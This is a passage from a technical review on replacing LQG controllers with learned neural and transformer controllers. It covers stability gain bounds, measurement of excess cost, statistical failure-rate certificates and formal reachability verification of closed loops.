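where $\Delta\chi_t$ is the difference between their full states, $\kappa$ depends on the starting points and $d$ contains the disturbance and sensor noise. The runs converge to within a tube whose width is proportional to the largest disturbance. With Gaussian noise the largest disturbance keeps growing slowly, so the tube has no fixed width. For an assessor, the weaker result means that a test from one starting state may not predict the behaviour from another, even under identical disturbances.

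The observer condition may be harder to meet than the condition on the network. The extended Kalman filter generally doesn't qualify because its guarantee is only local. Revay and colleagues propose training a recurrent equilibrium network as the observer. The network is contracting by construction, and training makes it match the plant's equations as closely as possible. If the mismatch at each step is at most $\rho$ and there is no noise, the estimation error eventually falls below a constant times $\rho/(1-\alpha)$. They demonstrated this on a simulated combustion-like process with 51 state variables and one sensor in the middle. The remaining mismatch violates the theorem's requirement of an exact observer, so the engineer has to treat it as a modelling error.

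Barbara, Wang and colleagues tested the controller on a three-state nonlinear plant with two noisy sensors. The training objective penalized the size of the command, with a heavy penalty beyond a soft limit. Always outputting zero would minimize this objective but leave the plant unstable. The trained network reduced the objective well below the base controller's value in all ten training runs and kept the loop stable, even though the objective did not reward stability.

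For many nonlinear machines, engineers have only a linear feedback law designed around one operating point. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (Furieri, 2026) covers this case when the full state is measured. It shows that every smooth controller that makes nearby states converge exponentially can be written as a stabilising linear feedback plus the output of a locally stable system that responds to differences between the plant and an internal simulation. Conversely, every such combination is locally stabilising.

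The proof shows that a region of attraction exists but not how large it is. In a simulation, Furieri trained controllers with about 7,300 parameters to move a cart and pendulum past two obstacles. Over five seeds, the structured controller learned faster than either a memoryless network or an LSTM added directly to the linear feedback. The memoryless network failed on one seed because of instability. The LSTM eventually reached a comparable cost but had no guarantee.

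### Model error and the gain bound

Model error also lets the added action reach the innovations, even on a linear plant. Suppose each command moves the example plant 20% further than the filter's model predicts. The estimation error then follows

$$e_{t+1} = 0.406\,e_t + 0.2\,u_t + \text{noise}$$

and $u_t$ includes the added action. Substituting the filter and feedback equations gives the transfer function from $\tilde u$ to $\nu$:

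$$G(z) = \frac{0.2\,(z - 1.2)}{z^2 - 0.813\,z + 0.291}$$

Its largest gain is 0.352, for signals that repeat about every 6.5 steps. The small-gain condition therefore guarantees stability if the learned part's gain bound is below $1/0.352 = 2.84$. This limit is only slightly conservative, since a learned part that multiplies innovations by 2.96 makes the loop unstable.

Larger model errors lower the limit. For the weakened actuator, which has 60% of its modelled effect, the largest gain from added action to innovation is 0.80, and the limit falls to 1.25. Both limits assume that the input gain stays constant.

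The limit on the learned part's gain is even lower if the network receives raw readings instead of innovations. With the 20% error, the gain from added action to reading is 1.81, so the learned part's gain has to stay below 0.55. With an exact model, this limit rises only to 0.59, whereas a network that receives innovations needs no limit on its gain.

Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses*, derive the same kind of condition for stable nonlinear plants, requiring the learned part's gain to be less than one divided by the gain of the model error. They expect the model error's gain to be unknown in practice and suggest lowering the learned part's gain until the loop is stable. That may produce a working controller, but a safety case needs a bound on the model error from physics or measurement. *Distributed Performance Boosting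 through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (2026) extends the condition to networks of connected plants and describes the same trade-off, in which a smaller gain for the learned part widens the margin but rules out more controllers.

Revay and colleagues fitted recurrent equilibrium networks to vibration measurements from an F-16 to test how much bounding the network's gain increases its error. The error was 16.2% of the signal with no prescribed bound, 17.2% with a bound of 100, and 30.0% with a bound of 10. For the network with a bound of 10, a search for the most damaging input change found a gain of at least 8.8, so the bound was close to the network's true sensitivity.

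The restriction can be looser if it varies with frequency. On the example plant with the 20% error, a constant added action reaches the innovation with a gain of only 0.084. A correction could therefore have a gain of up to about 12 for very slow signals, as long as it stayed below the limit at every other frequency. An engineer can use this by placing a fixed linear filter before or after the network and applying the gain bound to the network alone.

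Barbara, Wang and colleagues used such a filter in their third experiment, a linear cart and pole whose pole mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms, while the model assumed 0.2. They first gave the Kalman filter very large disturbance covariances so that the base loop was stable over the whole range. With their settings, a network fed with innovations could have about 230 times as much gain at every frequency as one fed with readings.

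They trained on random masses and tested on runs up to eight times as long as the training runs. The network that received innovations was stable at every mass tested, and its cost was close to that of a steady-state LQG controller that knew the true mass. An LSTM that received readings performed well over most of the range but became unstable at small masses. LSTMs that replaced the whole controller did not reliably learn to stabilise the plant, and even the best of them diverged in runs longer than the training runs.

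Nonlinearity also helped in this experiment, even though the plant is linear. A linear correction with the same guarantee levelled off at a much higher cost, and an LQG controller designed for 0.2 kilograms did worse over the range of masses. Barbara, Wang and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear network learned to adapt to the mass. Removing the frequency filter raised the final cost, and feeding readings instead of innovations to the gain-limited network raised it far more.

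The method needs a good observer and a reliable bound on the gain from added action to innovation. For the cart and pole, Barbara, Wang and colleagues could calculate that gain from a linear model with one uncertain mass. They leave tight bounds for complex systems such as robots to future work.

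## Measuring how far the trained controller is from optimal

The matrix inequalities and the contracting networks guarantee stability but do not limit the excess cost, so a stable controller can still perform badly and the engineer has to measure the excess. On a linear plant with a known model, the excess depends only on how far each command lies from the one the LQG controller would have sent. Calculating it from these differences takes far less data than comparing the measured costs of the two controllers.

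### The excess-cost identity

Run a Kalman filter beside the learned controller, and give it the same readings and the commands that the learned controller actually sends. If the filter's estimate is $\hat x_t$, the LQG controller would send $-K\hat x_t$. The learned controller's deviation is therefore

$$\tilde u_t = u_t + K\hat x_t$$

The derivation of the LQG cost separated the average cost into the optimal cost $J^*$ and a part that depends on this deviation. Over $T$ steps, with the filter in steady state, it gives

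$$\frac1T E\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(x_t^\top Qx_t + u_t^\top Ru_t\right) = J^* + \frac1T E\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\tilde u_t^\top S\,\tilde u_t + \frac1T E\left[x_0^\top Px_0 - x_T^\top Px_T\right]$$

If the mean square of the state stays bounded, the last term vanishes as $T$ grows, which leaves the *excess-cost identity*:

$$J - J^* = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T E\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\tilde u_t^\top S\,\tilde u_t$$

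It holds for any causal controller, meaning one that uses only the readings it already has, whether linear or not.

Suppose a network on the example plant learns the right estimate but multiplies it by 0.894 instead of 0.794. Its deviation is then $-0.1\,\hat x_t$. The estimate has a variance of 2.05 in this loop, so the excess cost is $2.95 \times 0.01 \times 2.05 = 0.061$, or about 1.1% of the optimal 5.58. The excess is this small for a 13% gain error because it depends on the square of the deviation. An equal error in the other direction gives a slightly larger excess, 0.074, because the state varies more under weaker feedback.

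This difference is hard to detect by comparing measured costs. Noise makes the average cost fluctuate so much that separate runs of the two controllers would each need about 300,000 steps before the difference reached two standard deviations. The average of $\tilde u_t^\top S\,\tilde u_t$ gives the excess cost to within about 5% after 1,000 steps. Using the same noise in both runs brings the cost comparison closer to this precision, but as AL-Sunni and colleagues point out, the difference between two measured costs can still be negative, unlike the squared deviation.

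The measurement is only as accurate as the filter's model. With the weakened actuator, a filter that still used the old model would reproduce the existing LQG controller's commands exactly, so the measured excess would be zero although the true excess is 4.4. The filter must also receive each reading at the same time as the learned controller, for the same reason that an LQG benchmark must.

### Zero measured excess in an unstable loop

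The identity assumes that the state's mean square stays bounded. It therefore measures optimality and can't prove stability.

Suppose a controller for the example plant sends exactly the LQG command while the filter's estimate is within 7.5 of the target, and zero otherwise. The zero command is a crude model of how a network behaves outside the range of its training data. Under LQG control the estimate has a standard deviation of 1.49, so it leaves the range about once in two million steps, or every 28 hours at 20 steps per second. The plant then runs uncontrolled and its state usually grows by 20% per step, so the average cost is infinite. But if an engineer ran 1,000 tests of 500 steps each, there would be a nearly 80% chance that every test showed an excess cost of exactly zero.

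A bound on the deviation for every possible sequence of readings would rule this out. The deviation enters the plant in the same way as a learned correction to the LQG command, and $A - BK$ is stable, so a bounded deviation keeps the mean square bounded. On the example plant, a controller that never deviates by more than 0.1 has an excess cost of at most 0.03. Establishing such a bound requires a worst-case proof, because sampled runs cover only the readings that occurred.

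### What a short window of readings leaves out

Some learned controllers have no internal memory and instead receive a fixed number of past readings at every step. Substituting the LQG command into the filter's equation shows what such a window misses. The estimate then follows

$$\hat x_t = F\hat x_{t-1} + Ly_{t-1}, \qquad F = A - BK - LC$$

and applying this $n$ times gives the LQG command as

$$-K\hat x_t = -K\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}F^kL\,y_{t-1-k} \;-\; KF^n\hat x_{t-n}$$

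The sum depends only on the last $n$ readings, but the final term depends on everything before them, and no function of those $n$ readings can fully recover it.

The eigenvalues of $F$ are the poles of the LQG controller itself, which differ from the poles of the closed loop. On the example plant $F$ is $-0.387$, so five readings leave less than 1% of the old estimate. The excess cost falls even faster, because it depends on the square. The table gives the cost of keeping the first few LQG weights and dropping the rest:

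| Readings kept | Share of the old estimate left out | Excess cost | Excess as share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.87 | 34% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.29 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.039 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 0.0009 | 0.02% |

Training can recover part of the loss by adjusting the remaining weights. With one reading, the best weight cuts the excess from 1.87 to 0.37.

The remainder does not always shrink as the window grows, because an LQG controller can be unstable by itself even when its closed loop with the plant is stable. If the example plant's sensor noise variance and control penalty both drop from 1 to 0.05, both gains rise to 1.146. The closed loop becomes very fast, with both poles at 0.054, but the controller's own pole moves to $-1.093$. Each additional reading in the window makes the remainder's coefficient 9% larger in magnitude.

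A linear controller that acts on a window of $n$ readings is always stable by itself, because each reading stops affecting its output after $n$ steps. If the LQG controller is unstable, a windowed controller therefore can't get arbitrarily close to it, and its excess cost stays above some fixed positive amount however long the window is. The windowed controller may still stabilise the plant at a higher cost, as it does here.

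Some plants cannot be stabilised by any stable linear controller. According to *Remarks on Strong Stabilization and Stable H-infinity Controller Design* (Gümüşsoy and Özbay, 2020), a stable controller can stabilise a linear continuous-time plant only if the plant has an even number of poles between any two zeros on the positive real axis, including any zero at infinity. A pole balanced on a cart does not meet this condition if the only sensor measures the cart's position, because the plant then has a single unstable pole between a positive zero and a zero at infinity. Every linear controller that balances it must therefore be unstable by itself, which rules out any linear function of past cart positions. Near the balance point, the same limit applies to a smooth contracting network that reads the measurements directly.

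Adding past commands to the window removes the problem. The matrix $A - LC$ then governs the remainder instead of $F$, and it is stable whenever the Kalman filter is. In the fast version of the example plant, $A - LC$ equals 0.054, so two steps of readings and commands leave 0.3% of the old estimate. But the controller now receives its own past errors as inputs. AL-Sunni and colleagues avoided past commands for this reason and left the comparison to future work.

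A recurrent controller can carry old information forward, but it may have fewer memory variables than the LQG controller. For linear controllers, *On Controller Reduction in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control with Performance Bounds* (2022) gives sufficient conditions under which a reduced controller still stabilises the plant, and an upper bound on its cost.

### A transformer that reproduces the Kalman filter

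The transformer, the type of network behind large language models, is the main learned controller that works on a window. Its central operation, *attention*, takes a weighted average of the items in the window, with weights that depend on those items. This makes the transformer nonlinear, and small differences from a linear filter could in principle build up over time.

Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, prove that they need not. Their transformer receives its own last $H$ estimates along with the readings. From each pair it computes the estimate $\tilde x_i$ that one Kalman update would give, and then averages the results:

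$$\hat x_t = \sum_i \alpha_i\tilde x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \exp\left(-\beta\,\|\tilde x_i - \tilde x_t\|^2\right)$$

The most recent update always gets the largest weight. An older update gets a comparable weight only if it is nearly identical to the most recent one, so including it adds little error. A large enough $\beta$ therefore keeps the output as close to the Kalman filter's as desired at all times. For the example plant, with five pairs and a permitted difference of 0.1, the paper's formula gives a $\beta$ of about 1,300.

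The closed loop is harder to analyse because a different estimate leads to a different command, which changes later readings. Goel and Bartlett treat the difference between the averaged estimate and the latest Kalman update as a small bounded disturbance on the LQG loop. Because that loop is stable, the disturbed state stays within a chosen distance of the state under exact LQG control, and the cost can come as close to the optimum as desired. Without noise, the state enters a small ball around the target but may not converge to the target itself. Goel and Bartlett call such a controller weakly stabilising.

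Because this transformer feeds back its own estimates, it is effectively a recurrent controller, and an unstable $F$ does not degrade it. But Goel and Bartlett calculated its weights from the plant matrices and both gains, so their result shows that suitable weights exist for a known plant. They leave open whether training would find such weights.

### Transformers trained to imitate LQG controllers

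AL-Sunni and colleagues studied that question in November 2026. They trained one transformer with about 204,000 parameters to imitate the optimal LQG controllers of 15 simulated plants, including a vehicle suspension and a six-joint robot arm. At each step, the transformer received the last 20 readings, the cost weights and the noise covariances. It did not receive the plant matrices or a state estimate, so it had to infer from the readings which plant it was controlling.

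Training used 11.25 million windows recorded from the LQG controllers, so the training loss did not cover the readings that the transformer's own commands produce. This is the usual weakness of imitation. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when the plant may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run. It also shows that imitation avoids this growth if the recorded data are spread widely enough. Noise helps spread the data, and AL-Sunni and colleagues relied on it to push their recorded runs away from the nominal paths.

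They then measured the deviation with the transformer in the loop, using a Kalman filter with the true plant matrices. For each run, they divided the total of $\tilde u_t^\top S\,\tilde u_t$ by the cost of the LQG controller under the same noise. None of the 6,300 runs on 28 plants diverged. The median ratio was 0.4% on the 15 plants seen in training and 1.0% on the other 13 after fine-tuning. The ratio was highest for a Segway, at 2.7%, and a vibrating beam, at 2.3%.

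These gaps are small, but the test conditions were favourable. The plants seen in training had exactly the same matrices in the test, so those results include no model mismatch. For each new plant, fine-tuning used 54 runs of that plant's own optimal LQG controller, or up to nine minutes of data. Someone who can supply those runs has already designed the controller that the transformer is meant to replace, so the transformer would need another advantage, such as using one set of weights for many cost settings.

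Each run also lasted at most 500 steps, or ten seconds. A mode that grows by 0.1% per step would grow by only 65% in that time, which noise could easily hide. In ten minutes, it would grow by a factor of about ten trillion. AL-Sunni and colleagues provide no stability certificate and list one as future work.

### A certificate for the noise-free case

The same group does have a certificate for a simpler problem. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier transformer trained on plants with no noise and a fully measured state. In 9,675 runs, with plant parameters varied by up to 10%, its median gap was 0.022% on plants seen in training and 0.19% on new ones. The largest gaps occurred on plants with fast unstable or lightly damped modes, which amplify small imitation errors.

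A follow-up from September 2026 with the same main title, *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026), turns such tests into a statistical guarantee. Without noise, the cost of any single run over $\tau$ steps is exactly

$$x_0^\top Px_0 - x_\tau^\top Px_\tau + \sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\tilde u_t^\top S\,\tilde u_t, \qquad \tilde u_t = u_t + Kx_t$$

The first term is the optimal cost from that starting state over all time. Dividing the sum by this term gives the run's relative excess $X$, and the cost at any point during the run is at most $1 + X$ times the optimum. We don't need to assume boundedness for this because the horizon is finite.

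For each of the 28 plants, the threshold was the largest $X$ in 200 simulations. Each plant was then simulated 1,000 more times, for 500 steps each, to count how many runs exceeded the threshold. An exact binomial formula converts this count into an upper limit on the probability that a new run exceeds the threshold. The limit was below 3.1% for every plant, with 95% confidence for each plant separately.

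Each certificate's threshold for excess cost matters as much as its probability. Twenty plants had a threshold below 10%, and nine of those were below 1%, but the inverted pendulum's was 1,100%. With 95% confidence, then, at least 98.8% of the pendulum's runs have a cost no more than about 12 times the optimum. Its median excess was 4.4%, but its worst run had an excess of about 6,200%, so reporting only the median would have hidden a serious fault.

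The certificate covers only new runs drawn from the same distribution of plants, cost weights and starting states. It doesn't limit how badly the remaining runs may go or what happens after step 500. Bin Mohaya and colleagues note that switching to the optimal controller at that point would cap the total cost, but this requires the plant model. They also prove a worst-case result, in which the state never leaves a certain region, but do not evaluate its constants for any of the plants.

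### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

The binomial formula is simplest when no trial fails. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand clean trials therefore support a failure rate of at most 0.3%. Higher confidence takes more trials. At 99.9999% confidence, the 3 becomes 13.8, so Xie and colleagues' 150,000 clean runs of their reactor controller gave a limit of one in 10,000. AL-Sunni and colleagues ran 225 tests on each plant without divergence, which supports a divergence rate of at most about 1.3% per run for any one plant.

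The controller that sends zero beyond 7.5 fails in about one 500-step run in 4,000, so if 1,000 runs finish without a failure, the limit of 0.3% per run is correct. But each run lasts 25 seconds at 20 steps per second, so that limit is compatible with a failure every two to three hours of operation.

Safety-critical systems need far lower failure rates. For large passenger aircraft in the United States, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets a guideline probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less, for a failure that would kill several people. By the $3/n$ rule, supporting that rate takes about three billion failure-free hours. The FAA also generally considers numerical analysis alone insufficient evidence.

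In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long such testing would take. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years, even with 10,000 copies running at once. Fixing each fault and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten this enough. Using data from six programs, they calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of real-time testing. Retraining a network after each failure creates a similar problem, because the new weights make a new controller and the count of failure-free trials starts again.

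Simulation can run faster than real time, though Butler and Finelli doubted that this would help with flight control, because real-time software typically used the full capacity of its computer. A small network may need less. Xie and colleagues' network takes 0.057 milliseconds per command, so at 20 commands per second it needs about four seconds for an hour of flight. On 10,000 processor cores, three billion hours of commands would take two weeks, plus the time to simulate the plant. The simulator is the harder problem, because a claim of one failure in a billion hours requires its gusts, sensor faults and starting states to be realistic even for events that rare, and no test programme collects enough data to check this.

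*Importance sampling* reduces the number of simulations needed to estimate a failure rate. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes its use for near-collisions, which are too rare to estimate by drawing encounters at random. The engineer draws dangerous encounters more often than they occur, then weights each result by its true probability divided by the probability of drawing it. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate.

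Importance sampling can require far fewer draws than direct sampling. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws. Estimating that probability to within 10% takes about 350 million draws by direct sampling, but about 570 when drawing from a Gaussian centred on 5 and reweighting. The $3/n$ rule doesn't apply to weighted results, but *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that other inequalities, such as Hoeffding's and Bennett's, give finite-sample guarantees for them.

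To choose the new distribution well, the engineer has to know roughly where the controller fails. The cross-entropy method searches for these failure regions by adapting the distribution over several rounds. If it misses a region, the estimated failure rate can be far too low, because the simulations will contain few or no failures from there.

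## Verifying the trained closed loop

Formal verification computes bounds that hold for every starting state in a chosen set, so it can't miss a failure region there the way sampling can. The outcome is a proof about the equations the engineer supplied, a counterexample, or no answer because the bounds were too loose or time ran out.

A network trained by imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning has no stability proof. A controller that is stable by design may still need a proof that it stays within safe limits.

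### Plant state and memory together

A recurrent controller's command depends on its memory, so the same plant state, such as a given height and velocity, can lead to different motions. The engineer therefore has to verify the joint system, whose state contains both the plant state and that memory.

Under LQG control and without noise, the example plant follows $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - 0.794\,\hat x_t$. A verifier that uses only separate ranges for $x$ and $\hat x$, each between −1 and 1, must allow for $x = 1$ with $\hat x = -1$, so it can bound the next state only to within about ±2. If the estimate equals the state, the next state is within ±0.41.

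The looseness compounds if the verifier reduces its result to two separate ranges after every step. After ten steps, the computed range of $x$ exceeds ±200. The true range by then is ±0.005, even if the initial estimate was completely wrong.

For an LQG loop, the remedy is to use the estimation error $e = x - \hat x$ in place of $\hat x$, as in the proof of the separation principle. On the example plant, this gives

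$$x_{t+1} = 0.406\,x_t + 0.794\,e_t + w_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = 0.406\,e_t + w_t - 0.794\,v_t$$

Bounding $x$ and $e$ separately now works well. If both noises stay within ±0.1, any state with $|x| \le 0.6$ and $|e| \le 0.31$ leads to another state within the same limits. Checking this single step therefore proves that a loop that starts within the limits never leaves them.

Nobody knows in advance which variables would do the same for a trained network's memory, so the verifier has to track how the memory and plant state are related throughout the calculation.

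A similar problem occurs with memoryless controllers. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, point out that some earlier methods assume the network could issue either of its extreme commands in any state. Their own method bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the measurement, so each reading stays paired with roughly the command it causes. It also handles bounded disturbances and sensor noise. By also dividing the starting set into smaller pieces, they obtained bounds ten times tighter than an earlier method's in half the computing time.

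### Following the memory through time

The *reachable set* is the set of all states the loop can be in at a given time, from a given set of starting states. If it never includes an unsafe state, the loop is safe over the period the calculation covers. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, review three ways of computing it for recurrent networks, though most of the work on these methods studied the network outside a control loop.

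*Unrolling* copies the network once for each time step and passes each copy's memory to the next. The result is a long feedforward network, which ordinary verifiers can handle. But over ten seconds of flight, a controller with 64 units running at 20 steps per second becomes a network of 12,800 units. Most verifiers are designed for *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is *unstable* if its input could have either sign. An exact calculation has to consider both cases for each unstable unit, so $n$ unstable units can produce up to $2^n$ combinations.

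*Invariant inference* avoids the copies by finding a bound on the memory that every step preserves. Suppose one memory unit starts at zero and updates as $m_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,m_t + y_t)$, with readings between −1 and 1. If $m_t$ is at most 2, then $m_{t+1}$ is at most $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$, so the memory never exceeds 2. The verifier can replace the whole history with the range from 0 to 2 and check a single small network. However, Zhang and Xu warn that accumulated approximation errors may leave the result inconclusive. In a control loop, a bound on the memory alone also discards its relation to the plant state, which produced the range of ±2 above.

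*Star sets* preserve the relation between the plant state and the controller's memory. A star set is a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, with linear constraints on the weights. The plant state and the memory share these weights, so each memory value stays paired with the plant states that can occur with it. On the example plant, two weights, one for the initial state and one for the initial estimate, give the exact range at every step. When a ReLU unit is unstable, meaning its input can be positive or negative, the verifier either splits the star in two, which is exact, or encloses both cases in one larger star. A later version uses sparse star sets to handle larger problems.

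### Hybrid zonotopes

Zhang and Xu's own method needs neither unrolling nor splitting. It describes a set as

$$\left\{\,c + G^c\xi^c + G^b\xi^b \;:\; A^c\xi^c + A^b\xi^b = b\,\right\}$$

where each entry of $\xi^c$ can take any value between −1 and 1, and each entry of $\xi^b$ is either −1 or 1. This is a *hybrid zonotope*. Each unstable ReLU unit adds one binary entry, which records whether the unit is on or off, along with four continuous entries and three constraints. The description therefore grows in proportion to the number of unstable units, while the number of cases it contains can still double with each one. The hard work comes at the end, when a mixed-integer solver has to decide whether the set touches the unsafe region.

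The method computes pairs of states rather than single states:

$$S_t = \{(x_1, x_t)\}$$

Here $x_1$ is an initial state and $x_t$ is the state it leads to at time step $t$. Both come from the same values of $\xi^c$ and $\xi^b$, so the pairing is exact. Inside the network, Zhang and Xu pair each layer's previous memory with its current input in the same way.

The same pairs give both the forward and backward reachable sets. The forward reachable set consists of the second states of all pairs whose first state lies in the starting set. The *backward reachable set* consists of the first states of all pairs whose second state lies in the unsafe region. It contains all the starting states that lead to that failure at that time step, which helps the engineer find out what went wrong.

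Zhang and Xu limit the solver's work by letting the engineer choose how many unstable units to treat exactly. If a unit's input lies between $\alpha < 0$ and $\beta > 0$, its exact graph is two line segments. The smallest convex shape around them is a triangle with area $-\alpha\beta/2$, which needs no binary entry. The method ranks the unstable units of every layer and time step by this area, keeps the largest exact and replaces the rest with triangles. A unit with inputs from −1 to 1 has an area of 0.5 and ranks above one with inputs from −0.1 to 1, whose area is 0.05. Treating more units exactly never enlarges the computed set. If the set enlarged by the triangles avoids the unsafe region, the loop is safe. If it touches the region, the loop may still be safe, but the engineer has to treat more units exactly to find out.

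The main experiment is small. Its plant is a pair of carts with springs and dampers, with four state variables and a 0.1-second time step. Zhang and Xu trained one recurrent network with four memory units to imitate the plant, and another with eight to imitate a predictive controller. From one box of starting states, the number of unstable units rose from three at the second time step to nine at the fifth, 0.4 seconds after the start. Treating all nine exactly gave the exact reachable sets, and treating two exactly gave larger sets containing them. Zhang and Xu then chose a small unsafe region and computed every starting state from which the loop enters it at the fifth step. They report no running times.

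The loop in this experiment is simpler than the one an engineer would want to verify, because the controller receives the full state, there is no noise and every memory unit starts at zero. The plant in the proof is also a trained network, so the proof does not account for any difference between that network and the carts. That omission was avoidable because the carts follow linear equations, and Zhang and Xu write that their approach extends to nonlinear plant models.

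If the plant model has to be a trained network, the engineer can bound its error at each step and treat that error as a disturbance. For the example plant under LQG control, an error of up to 0.01 per step can move the state by at most 0.039 at any later time, so widening every reachable set by 0.039 makes the proof valid again.

### Faster control is harder to verify

A tenth of a second is a long time step for an aircraft, but shorter steps make verification harder. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) explains that a higher control frequency usually improves performance but requires the verifier to analyse more steps per second, each of which adds approximation error. It cites earlier results in which raising the frequency shrank the area that could be proved safe.

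ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues test their method on an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second while a network steers it from camera images. Earlier work assumed one steering command per second, but they allow the command to change continuously. They divide the two-variable state space (sideways position and heading error) into cells, and in each cell they replace the network with a linear function plus a band wide enough to contain the network's true output. Standard reachability software then finds which cells the aircraft can enter next. If no chain of cells leads from the starting cells to an unsafe one, the aircraft will stay on the runway however long it taxis.

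Dividing the state space into cells becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. At 100 cells per variable, two variables need 10,000 cells and eight need 10^16, so this method can't cover the memory of a typical recurrent network.

The proof also needs a mathematical description of every image the camera could produce. A second network provides this by generating images of 8 by 16 pixels from the aircraft's position, its heading and two variables that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof therefore holds for the generated images, but is not guaranteed to hold for images from a real camera.

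### Checking a Lyapunov function by branch and bound

With a Lyapunov function $V$, an engineer can verify the loop for unlimited time without tracing it step by step. The engineer has to show that $V$ decreases in one step from every joint state with $V \le c$, except the target.

Training can supply a candidate for $V$ but checks only the states it samples, so the verifier checks the rest by *branch and bound*. It takes a box of states and computes a guaranteed lower bound on how much $V$ falls anywhere in the box. If the bound is positive, $V$ falls throughout the box, which needs no further checking. If not, the verifier searches the box for a counterexample, a state where $V$ rises. If it finds none, it splits the box into smaller ones and repeats.

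For example, take the example plant with exact measurements and the command $u = -1.6\tanh(x)$, and let $V = |x|$. For positive $x$, the deviation shrinks if $0.2\,x < 1.6\tanh(x)$. (It can't overshoot by more than it started with, because $\tanh(x) \le x$.) To check all states from 0.1 to 5, the verifier compares the largest value of the left side with the smallest value of the right:

| Range of $x$ | Largest $0.2\,x$ | Smallest $1.6\tanh(x)$ | Result |
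|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 5 | 1.00 | 0.16 | Split |
| 2.55 to 5 | 1.00 | 1.58 | Proved |
| 0.1 to 2.55 | 0.51 | 0.16 | Split |
| 1.325 to 2.55 | 0.51 | 1.39 | Proved |
| 0.1 to 1.325 | 0.27 | 0.16 | Split |
| 0.7125 to 1.325 | 0.27 | 0.98 | Proved |
| 0.1 to 0.7125 | 0.14 | 0.16 | Proved |

Three splits complete the proof. If the engineer asked for a range up to 9, the verifier would find a counterexample such as $x = 8.5$, where the left side is 1.7 and the right side is 1.6. A range that includes zero, however small, never passes this test because the smallest value on the right is then zero. Verifiers therefore exclude a small neighbourhood of the target, which the engineer covers with a separate argument, usually based on the linearised loop.

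### The quadrotor benchmark

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares verifiers every year on hardware of equal cost. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark based on Lyapunov stability. One of its two loops has output feedback, like the replacements discussed here. In that loop, a small ReLU network controls a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, and a second small network serves as the observer. The Lyapunov function $V$ is quadratic, and the plant's equations contain sines and cosines. The observer's memory is its state estimate, so this is a recurrent controller whose memory has a physical meaning.

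The benchmark has eight input variables, and its two models have 210 and 406 parameters. The output-feedback loop has 20 problems, each of which requires a proof within 200 seconds over a random box that spans 30% of the region of interest in every dimension. The loop in which the controller receives the full state has another 20 problems, with larger boxes and a limit of 100 seconds.

The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a GPU, tightens them by gradient ascent and then applies branch and bound. In 2024 it scored 900 points in the track that included this benchmark, and the runner-up, PyRAT, scored 398.5. According to Wizwand's benchmark results page, *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, α,β-CROWN verified 40 properties, which would be all of them, and PyRAT verified 15. A newer method, Clip-and-Verify, also verified 40, but it examined 5.3 million subproblems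 where α,β-CROWN examined 142 million, and it cut the listed time from 115 seconds to 84.

These scores do not certify the quadrotor, because the 20 boxes together cover at most 0.13% of the region. In eight dimensions, a box that spans 30% of each side fills less than 0.01% of the region, and covering all of it would take 65,536 boxes of that size. The work is easy to divide among many processors, but each additional memory variable would multiply the number of boxes by four.

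*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a simplified successor in which a trained ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations. The model has 275 parameters and six inputs, and its description mentions no observer. Each problem covers a ring $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$, which excludes the difficult states near the target. Removing the sines and cosines allows the use of tools that handle only ReLU units, but a proof then applies to a learned model of the quadrotor, as in Zhang and Xu's experiment.

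Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN again placed first, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. A new file format introduced that year allows one property to involve several networks, or several uses of the same network. The previous format couldn't express this, so the designers of the Lyapunov benchmark had to build the controller, the observer, the plant and $V$ into one network. The new format should make closed-loop problems easier to pose, but not to solve.

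The largest output-feedback loop in these results is the 2024 quadrotor, with eight variables and at most 406 parameters. The largest loop with an unrestricted recurrent memory is Zhang and Xu's, with 12 memory units and five time steps. The quadrotor policy that Eschmann and colleagues flew has about five times as many parameters as the benchmark loop, and AL-Sunni and colleagues' transformer has about 500 times as many. These gaps are large, although parameter count is only a rough guide to difficulty because the number of variables and unstable units matters more.

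### Finding the function and the proof together

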